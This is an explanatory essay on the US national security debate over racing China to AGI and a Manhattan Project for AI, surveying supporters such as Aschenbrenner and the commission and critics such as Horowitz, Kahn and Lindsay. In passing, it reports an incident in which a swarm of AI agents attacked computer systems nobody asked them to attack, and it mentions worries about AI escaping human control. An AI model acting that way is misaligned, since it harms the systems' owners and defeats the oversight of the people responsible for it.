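# National security critiques of the AGI race and of a Manhattan Project for AI

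## What the dispute is about and who takes part

The dispute is over whether the United States should race China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Critics replied that the country was chasing the wrong goal. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, describes a nation training for a sprint to AGI when it faces a marathon to put AI to use.

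### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* is an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A single system that could draft a contract, design a chemistry experiment and plan an army's fuel supply, each as well as a professional, would probably qualify, though this depends on the definition. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The commission's definition starts at human level but ends with much more capable systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, points out that other definitions use economic measures instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 per cent. A forecast or a claim about military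 power can therefore be right on one definition and wrong on another.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Such a system could, for example, finish in a month the weapons research that would occupy a national laboratory for decades. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence rather than AGI because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military lead. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, calls the usual description of superintelligence "more of a placeholder than a definition" in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks it is more productive to ask what such a system could not do.

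A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. That same volume contains three very different timelines. Miles Brundage, who heads an institute for AI verification, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, assumed it was 15 to 30 years away.

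*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to much stronger AI. A fast takeoff takes months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Two teams of writers set out rival expectations in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI systems automate AI research. This loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, is usually called an intelligence explosion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year gains like those from earlier technologies.

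A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sets the standard at "complete world domination". A state that could disable every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone fired them might meet that standard. Better drones and a faster-growing economy would be very useful but would fall well short of it.

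The critics' favourite comparison is between AI and a *general-purpose technology*, one that raises output across many sectors once they reorganise around it. Electricity is the standard example. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) recount in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that nearly nine decades passed between Alessandro Volta's battery of 1799 and Nikola Tesla's work on alternating current, and that most homes waited many more years for a power outlet. No single country or company captured the market. *Diffusion* is the spread of such a technology into everyday use across firms, government and the armed forces. Horowitz and Kahn illustrate it with the car. A German invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company, came to dominate the early car market because of its production methods, not its engines.

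*Strategic stability* is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman trace the idea to a 1990 joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union. The statement gave priority to "highly survivable systems", meaning weapons that a first strike could not reliably destroy, such as a missile submarine hidden at sea. An attacker who cannot find the submarine must expect retaliation, and so gains little by attacking.

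### Five claims in one argument

Supporters and critics alike tend to treat the case for racing as a single proposition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it apart into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. They treat a fast takeoff as a supporting argument. For the American debate it helps to fold the point about national security into the claim of decisive advantage, to make takeoff a claim of its own and to add the policy that supporters want, which gives a chain of five links:

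1. AGI is near, within years and not decades.
2. Takeoff is fast, so that a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in ability.
3. The first state to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. China is racing for the same prize.
5. A national project is the best response.

A critic may reject one of these claims and accept the others. Someone can believe that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still deny that it will let anyone dominate a nuclear-armed country. Someone else can accept that AGI would give a decisive advantage but doubt that China is racing to build it, and so see much less urgency.

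The claim of decisive advantage depends heavily on the claim of fast takeoff because, as Katzke and Futerman note, advantage is relative. If each advance brings a modest gain, rivals can start their own projects and keep rough parity. If the gain comes in one leap, they have no time to do so. Katzke and Futerman add that even a fast takeoff would not be enough unless the new system also undermined a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

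Even if takeoff is slow, however, an early lead may not fade. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. In some simulations, the follower closed the gap through imitation and investment. In others, the leader learned from deploying its systems, reinvested the proceeds and pulled further ahead without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma describes economic dominance, a lower bar than Bostrom's, and the model assumes that AGI works reliably and can perfectly replace human labour.

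Readers most easily miss the step from the first four claims to a national project. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", but as Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe it in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the plan called for removing barriers to innovation. That is a way of racing through private companies, and it does not need a government programme to build AGI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Washington's strategy as maximum acceleration combined with denying chips and technology to Beijing, which is also not a Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, but conclude from this that states should agree not to pursue it, because a rival that believes the same thing will see an American project as a threat to its survival.

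### What AI can do in December 2026

Most of the texts in this dispute date from 2024 and 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The strongest public systems now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The older sceptics were therefore writing about weaker systems. Horowitz and Kahn, for example, wrote in September 2025 that the most advanced language models still suffered from "shallow reasoning", and newer models have clearly surpassed the ones they described. Their argument about adoption does not depend on that claim.

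### The participants

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sorts people into three groups by what they expect from AI. Sprinters think AGI is imminent and decisive, marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, and skeptics see a likeness to the dot-com bubble. These groups have no obvious place for people whose main concern is that the race could start a war, or for those who expect AGI but doubt that it will be decisive. Four groups fit the literature better.

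**Supporters of racing.** The most official supporter is the commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. All 12 of its members voted to approve the 2024 report, and two of them, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who was by then vice chair, discussed the AGI proposal with Axios (2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much of the intellectual case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which says that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. Company leaders have made a related argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both tied the prospects of a more democratic world to democracies developing advanced AI before authoritarian states do. Webster acknowledges that such people have money at stake but warns against dismissing their position for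 that reason. He also counts Ben Buchanan, from the national security community, among the sprinters, and attributes such analysts' view to their technical assessments and their wariness of the Chinese Communist Party's secrecy.

Some critics doubt that AGI is near. Michael Horowitz, the best placed of them in the policy world, directs Perry World House, a centre for global policy at the University of Pennsylvania, and is a senior political scientist at RAND. He and Lauren Kahn think that AI will probably advance step by step, and they want Washington to put rapid adoption of AI ahead of a race to build something that may never exist. They do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI. Jon Lindsay is blunter. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he writes that the excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, partly because the definitions are "all over the map". An earlier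 essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that expecting AGI later than 2027, the date in some forecasts, is enough to change which policy makes sense. That matters even to people who expect AGI eventually.

Some critics take AGI seriously but deny that it brings automatic dominance. Fearon argues that a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons is dangerous to invade, whatever software the attacker has. He deliberately uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AGI being far off. The CNAS report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and finds that a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military capability and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. In *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, July 2025), Jim Mitre, who leads RAND's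 division for global and emerging risks, and Colin Kahl count five separate races between the United States and China. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* sets out the same five, and says the United States may have a narrow lead in the race to AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other four.

**Some critics worry chiefly about war.** Mueller, who has spent much of his career on military strategy, writes about the preventive attack, in which a state strikes to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Such an attack requires leaders to believe that a rival is about to win, whether or not AGI would work as advertised. He and David Frelinger argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage, is a serious risk to American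 security. They would spend on resilience so that the country could ride out whatever path the technology takes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, proposes resilience along with mutual restraint and assurance between the powers. Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, at Oxford, share the fear of war, but they also worry about losing control of AI and about concentrated power at home.

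The groups overlap, and a single institution may publish work from several of them. RAND has published the case for a diffusion marathon, Sytsma's model of lasting economic dominance, and Mueller's work on preventive attack. Horowitz and Mitre, who are placed in different groups here, co-edited the volume that contains Fearon's chapter.

A person's timeline for AGI also doesn't determine which policy they favor. Brundage, who had the shortest timeline of the three in that volume, thinks unrestrained competition invites disaster because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps, who had the longest, argues that a faster race could be safer if the powers can observe each other's progress. In her view, the dangerous time is the long period before AGI when each side has to guess what the other can do.

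## The case for racing to AGI and for a national project

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing to AGI in June 2024, and later supporters have mostly defended parts of it. His argument begins with a forecast about computing power and ends with a forecast about the US government.

### From trend lines to a state project

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". He based the date on extending current trends. He estimated that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) each year, and that better algorithms add about the same again. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. He added a further gain from "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how a model can use its existing abilities, for instance by turning a chatbot into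 an agent. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size to produce systems that could do an AI researcher's job.

From then on AI would speed up its own development. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government, Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AGIs making a decade's progress in AI research within a year. At that rate, a rival six months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be five years of progress. His case depends on this step more than on any other, because it turns a small lead into a large one. There is now some evidence that this acceleration has started, though it is still far slower than he imagines. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing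 ability to build the next generation of AI.

Superintelligence would then speed up weapons research as it had sped up AI research. According to the chapter summary reproduced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), it would provide "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of decades routed a large Iraqi army. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. The threats he lists include superhuman hacking and stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent before it was used. The drone swarms are important to his argument because a state that keeps its nuclear deterrent is hard to dominate.

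A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can copy the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever takes the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thought that the private laboratories were not on course to keep out even North Korea, let alone Chinese intelligence once it had made the weights its top priority. Real protection would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and guards on the data centres. He doubted that any private company could do this alone, and said that security by itself was almost enough to require a government project.

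Aschenbrenner therefore predicts that the state will take over AGI development. He presents this more as a forecast than a recommendation, and says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down the coronavirus for weeks, then shut the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expected alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and a working project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so nothing would need to be nationalised. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project and he does not want to repeat that.

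Preventing theft is only one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the government in charge. He also argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, leaving it with a company means trusting a chief executive with something like a private nuclear arsenal, whereas courts, elections and military law have been used for centuries to restrain governments. He thinks a company would also make some safety decisions badly. Suppose tests on a new system look ambiguous and its developers want to delay the next training run by three months, but then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the current model and is pushing ahead. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident a government would decide well whether to delay, but he thinks competing start-ups would do worse, since any of them could gain by skipping the delay.

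The essay is also more cooperative than its reputation suggests. He wants the United States to have a clear lead partly so that it can give up some of that lead for safety. He proposes pooling resources with allies, as Roosevelt and Churchill did for the atomic bomb in their secret Quebec Agreement. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses. This offer resembles the bargain behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The plan assumes that the United States builds superintelligence first and that China would rather accept the offer than fight.

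His technical forecasts have held up much better than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's predictions as of May 2026, finds that most of the technical ones had come true, had gained support or were on track. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the political forecasts could still prove right. But he expected technical progress to cause the political response, and much of that progress has occurred without it.

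### What the commission asked Congress to do

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea in its report, whose first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." an AGI capability. The Commission's definition of AGI starts at systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and extends to much stronger ones, so the programme's target is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

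The commission then recommended two specific actions. The first was for Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the funding for them, with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, which is poorly suited to a company deciding whether to build a data centre and power supply that will take years to pay off. A multiyear contract gives the company a customer for the whole period.

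The other action the commission wanted was for the Secretary of Defense to give items in the AI ecosystem a "DX" rating, which would help AI projects get scarce supplies. American law lets the government put a priority rating on orders that matter for national defence, and suppliers must fill those orders before ordinary commercial ones. The lower rating, DO, puts an order ahead of unrated orders, and the higher rating, DX, puts it ahead of both. If a factory could make only ten large transformers a year and a DX-rated data centre needed all ten, an electricity company would have to wait, and so would an army base with a DO rating. The rating doesn't increase supply, so it helps AI projects only by making other buyers wait longer.

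The recommendation proposes much less than Aschenbrenner does. It sets no budget and would not merge the laboratories or put them behind government security. It would pay private companies to go faster and help them get parts. That addresses the worry that America might build AGI too slowly, but it does nothing about theft, which Aschenbrenner considered almost enough reason on its own to have a national project.

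Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal to Reuters when the report came out. He said that countries that exploit periods of rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. Schriver and Kuiken were still defending the proposal in February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning.

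### Security before speed

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by Gladstone AI, examines what a serious project would need. Gladstone advises the US government on AI risk, and its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, drew on interviews with people who had worked in special operations, intelligence, data-centre construction and the leading laboratories. They concluded that existing facilities were vulnerable to both theft and sabotage. According to the study, an attack costing tens of thousands of dollars could disable a multibillion-dollar data centre for months. Many critical components also come from China, which could tamper with them or delay replacements.

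The study supports a national project only if it is secure, can keep control of the AI it builds, and has checks on the small group of people who would command it. If the United States concentrates its best researchers and chips in one effort without first securing it, the project will be an attractive target, and the country may end up funding China's superintelligence as well as its own. The Harrises therefore want security designed into the data centres from the start, because it is very hard to add later.

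This changes what counts as being ahead. On the commission's approach, more money and faster construction always help, whereas on Gladstone's, a laboratory that trains a better model but leaks it has helped its rival, and a slower laboratory that can keep its secrets may be in the stronger position. The security argument also holds up fairly well if some of the other premises are false. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is decades off might not want Chinese intelligence to have a copy of every leading American model. But that person has less reason to accept a single national project than strict security rules for private companies. Critics also object to the project's design, including whether it could be kept secret or on course.

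### Amodei's version, with a speed limit

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the democracies to stay ahead but has never asked for a Manhattan Project. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. With the resulting lead, the coalition would use military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot for countries that backed it. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually prefer this deal to continued competition.

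*A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes a sharper version of the argument that Amodei made in early 2025. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides, and he feared that China could then pull ahead by putting more of its talent, capital and industrial base into military uses. If it could not, the world would be unipolar, "at least temporarily". In a 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes the American lead in compute as substantial and says the main task is to avoid squandering it.

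By September 2026 Amodei was also asking his own industry to slow down, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

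As Bauschard (2026) reports the argument in *The Race to What?*, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, because beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies were six months ahead, they could take six months for extra caution, and export controls that held China back by another three would raise that to nine. This explains how Amodei can ask for a slowdown at home and for tighter chip controls in the same essay. It also means that he is not asking for a race at full speed. He wants the lead largely so that companies can use the time for caution, whereas someone who wanted to maximise the lead would treat each month of delay as a loss.

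Amodei (2026) puts numbers on this in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants Congress to pass a law on frontier AI. Its most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to help improve future models. The law would target the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner expects to produce a decisive lead, and would leave most other uses of AI alone. On China, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills on chips and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

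*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with less than it asks of others. It will wait 14 days rather than 60 to 90, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposal would slow the race modestly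 rather than halt it.

Some critics consider it even less significant. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

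Lifland's deeper objection is that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the lead is too short however carefully the United States uses it, and a deal with China becomes necessary. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, a lead of about that length, extended by export controls, might be enough. They disagree more about how hard the safety problem is than about China.

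The two halves of Amodei's plan may also conflict, because the export controls that provide time for the second step could make the third harder to reach. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap. Another Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any agreement on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place.

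Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear a Chinese lead, expect AI to accelerate its own development, and want to use some of the American lead for safety work. They disagree about the government's role. Aschenbrenner thought regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly but would not be enough in an intelligence explosion, so he wanted the state to run the effort. Amodei wants regulation to slow the explosion down, and would leave the companies in private hands.

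### Which premises the argument needs

Aschenbrenner's full case for racing depends on nearly all of the five claims. The exact date of AGI matters least. A secure project would take years to set up, so there is a reason to start early even if AGI comes in 2032 rather than 2027. But if it comes in 2050, merging the laboratories now would be a very expensive mistake. The case is much harder to make without a fast takeoff, unless a lead can compound through the economy, as it does in some of Sytsma's simulations.

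The case for racing depends less on the claim that China is racing for AGI than the rhetoric suggests. A country can steal a model even if it never planned to build one. Amodei's version of the argument requires only that Chinese companies would overtake American companies that slowed down for long enough, which could be true even if Beijing cared mostly about factories and robots.

Supporters also assume, though they rarely list it as a premise, that whoever wins the race will control what they have built. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats it as a tool the state can control when he discusses China. If control fails, it matters much less who came first. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone both recognize this, which is one reason the projects they propose include safety work, while the commission's recommendation includes none.

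Supporters can also make their case if they have considerable doubt that AGI would be decisive. A state might pay a lot to remove a small chance of being dominated by a rival, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose, for illustration, that the first state to reach AGI has a 5 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that a national project would lower China's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. The project would then lower the chance of Chinese dominance by 1 percentage point (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). If Americans would value avoiding that outcome at $300 trillion, roughly ten years of national output, the project would be worth up to $3 trillion.

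The insurance argument is less robust to doubts about the project itself. Unlike ordinary insurance, which doesn't make a fire more likely, a race might raise the risk of war or of an AI that nobody controls. In the example, a project that raised the chance of some equally bad outcome by more than one percentage point would leave the country worse off even if it cost nothing. Much cheaper measures, such as guarding the weights and enforcing export controls, might also provide much of the same protection. A critic who puts the chance of decisive advantage at 5 per cent therefore still has to argue either that the project would add more danger than it removes or that something cheaper would do.

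## The case for putting adoption before superintelligence

The commission and Amodei both judge the contest with China largely by who has the strongest model. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think that how widely and how well a country uses AI matters more. They made this case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which Foreign Affairs published in September 2025, when talk of AGI was common in Washington. They cite one senator who told a 2024 hearing that the latest predictions put AGI one to three years away, and another who introduced a bill to give the Pentagon an AGI steering committee. Horowitz is a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for emerging capabilities. In August 2025, he and Radha Iyengar Plumb, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, raised a related worry in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*

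### No agreed finish line

As Horowitz and Kahn describe the racing argument, it assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will take all the gains, leaving nothing for whoever comes second. They reply that people disagree about what counts as reaching AGI. With so many definitions in use, a policy of getting there first has no clear target.

RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that in the last days of 2025, a group of technology commentators on X decided that AGI had arrived, because updates to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code let it finish complex tasks with much less supervision. If they were right, the race should have been over, yet the laboratories carried on as before. Officials use such terms just as loosely. The Pentagon now has a "Super Intelligence Office" whose job is to get AI tools to the troops, according to an announcement that Soldier Systems (2026)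 published.

A vague target would be a practical problem for a national project. The commission wants the government to sign multiyear contracts, which would have to specify what the contractors must deliver and when the payments end. The objection is weaker against Aschenbrenner, whose argument depends on a fairly definite threshold, the point at which AI can do an AI researcher's job. A government could watch for that without defining AGI.

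Horowitz and Kahn also expect AI progress to be incremental, "for now, and possibly forever". If so, the leader would never make the sudden leap it needs to shut everyone else out. Their main evidence was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Altman had said beforehand that OpenAI's work would reshape history, but the model looked to them like a normal advance. That same month, Altman called AGI "not a useful concept". This is weak evidence about the next decade because it rests mainly on one underwhelming release.

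### From invention to use

Their central argument is that even a transformative model changes little until people use it. They expect adoption to take a long time and the gains to spread across countries, as happened with electricity and the car.

AI projects often stall between demonstration and routine use. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88 per cent of pilot projects never reached production, and a forecast by the research company Gartner that 40 per cent of deployments of AI agents would be scrapped by 2027. They attribute many of these failures to poor integration or to a mismatch between the AI and the problem. A model that predicts engine failures, for instance, is little use to an air force if it cannot read the maintenance records, or if mechanics are not allowed to order a part until the old one breaks.

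The comparison with electricity works better for economic strength than for weapons. The United States built the atomic bomb at a few secret sites and used it three weeks after the first test, without waiting for nuclear technology to spread through the economy. If a superintelligent system in one data centre could design a decisive cyberweapon, it would hardly matter that hospitals and factories were slow to adopt AI. So the argument from diffusion defeats the case for racing only if there is also reason to think that AI is unlikely to produce a decisive weapon before it spreads through the economy.

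If there is no shortcut, the competition with China will be long. Horowitz and Kahn call it a marathon, as a CNAS commentary (2025) had in July and RAND did a few days after them. Horowitz and Kahn point to China's AI Plus initiative, which aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027. They acknowledge that Beijing is also investing in AGI, but think it cares more about applying the AI it has or will have soon. They fear that the United States could keep producing "the world's fanciest models" and still fall behind countries that make better use of AI.

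### What they want the government to do

Horowitz and Kahn want the federal government to start by training its own staff. Public employees of every kind would learn to use general AI systems and those designed for their jobs, and learn about automation bias, the tendency to overestimate an AI system's accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn thought this was a good time to begin because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were letting agencies use their models almost for free.

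Training achieves little if the computers are old and the data is scattered, so Horowitz and Kahn also want the government to modernise both. Agencies have kept records in separate systems for decades, which prevents an AI model from combining them. Horowitz and Kahn expect adoption at scale to require billions of dollars in procurement over several years, especially at the Pentagon. Much of the benefit would come from routine work such as maintenance, logistics and purchasing paperwork. They hope that success inside a large bureaucracy would also make private companies less nervous about adopting AI, and that government orders would give developers a reason to build practical tools.

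Finally, Horowitz and Kahn want the administration to follow through on expanding the National AI Research Resource, a government-backed pool of AI infrastructure and tools for researchers, educators and students. University scientists can make important discoveries about AI safety and efficiency but lack the computing power of a large AI company.

Some of this has begun. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive many internal requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. Even so, Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's employees had adopted AI, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a few large agencies accounted for most federal use.

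Nearly everything Horowitz and Kahn recommend would still be useful if AGI arrived, and they do not ask officials to stop thinking about it. A government with trained staff, usable data and quick procurement would be better placed to use AGI in 2028 than one without them. Their advice is therefore fairly safe to follow even for someone who thinks they are wrong about timelines, provided that the government also protects the most advanced models from theft.

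### Lindsay's harder version

Jon Lindsay, an associate professor at Georgia Tech who studies technology and war, thinks there is nothing to race towards. In his November 2025 essay, he puts the chance that AGI will appear in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He doesn't say exactly zero only because quantum mechanics gives even absurd events a small chance of happening.

One of Lindsay's complaints is that forecasts of AGI contradict themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others. The book says that AI will be a key determinant of world order, but also calls it "an unselectively destabilizing force". It also says that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay then applies the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. If a statement P is both true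 and false, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, because P is true. But P is also false, so Q must be true. Q could be paradise, extinction or a Chinese victory, and a forecast that supports all of them gives officials no reason to prepare for any one.

The logic is sound, but his examples are not clear contradictions. AI could upset the balance of power for a decade and then settle it, and a leader can have accurate missiles and unreliable intelligence at the same time. Aschenbrenner's argument that automated research leads to military superiority may be wrong, but it is consistent.

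Lindsay also thinks that too many people profit from the story of superintelligence. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech meant to persuade, whether or not it is true. AI companies need investors to pay for data centres, on which Morgan Stanley expected cumulative American spending to reach $3 trillion by 2029. Defence contractors can sell expensive weapons by warning that China or Russia might reach superintelligence first. In his view, promises of paradise and warnings of apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies. He compares this to cybersecurity, where people exaggerated the threat of catastrophic attacks and paid less attention to everyday espionage. He worries more about the money running out, since a financial crisis after an AI crash could do more harm to global security than an intelligence explosion.

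These incentives are a good reason to check the companies' claims against outside evidence, but they are not evidence that the claims are false. Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have mostly been accurate so far, regardless of who stood to gain from them.

The most durable part of Lindsay's case comes from his work with Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easy, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, and by judgment they mean deciding what matters. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a National Interest article drawn from the study, gives an example. A machine can predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

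Companies such as Amazon and FedEx have invested in good data and know what they want to predict. An army at war often has neither advantage. The enemy hides, lies and has every reason to corrupt the data, while political leaders may disagree about what they are fighting for. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) traces the difference to institutions, which give commercial AI a relatively orderly setting that may not exist in war. The National Interest article gives the example of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where just-in-time resupply could not have made up for a plan that failed to expect determined resistance. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make armies more complicated and more dependent on capable people.

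Some military writers expect the opposite. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. But it also calls on officers to understand war as deeply as they can. If machines fight too fast for anyone to intervene, commanders will have to use their judgment beforehand, when they give the machines orders. Someone still has to decide what the war is for, so this part of Lindsay's argument could hold even if AGI arrives.

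### Why a stronger claim is easier to refute

Horowitz and Kahn say that superintelligence is probably not imminent, which leaves room for the insurance argument. Lindsay's claim that it will almost certainly not exist by 2041 weakens the case for racing much more, because it rules out that argument. In the earlier example, a national project was worth up to $3 trillion. If AGI had only a one-in-ten chance of arriving in time for the project to matter, the project would still be worth up to $300 billion. At one chance in 10,000, it would be worth up to $300 million, too little to pay for a single large data centre.

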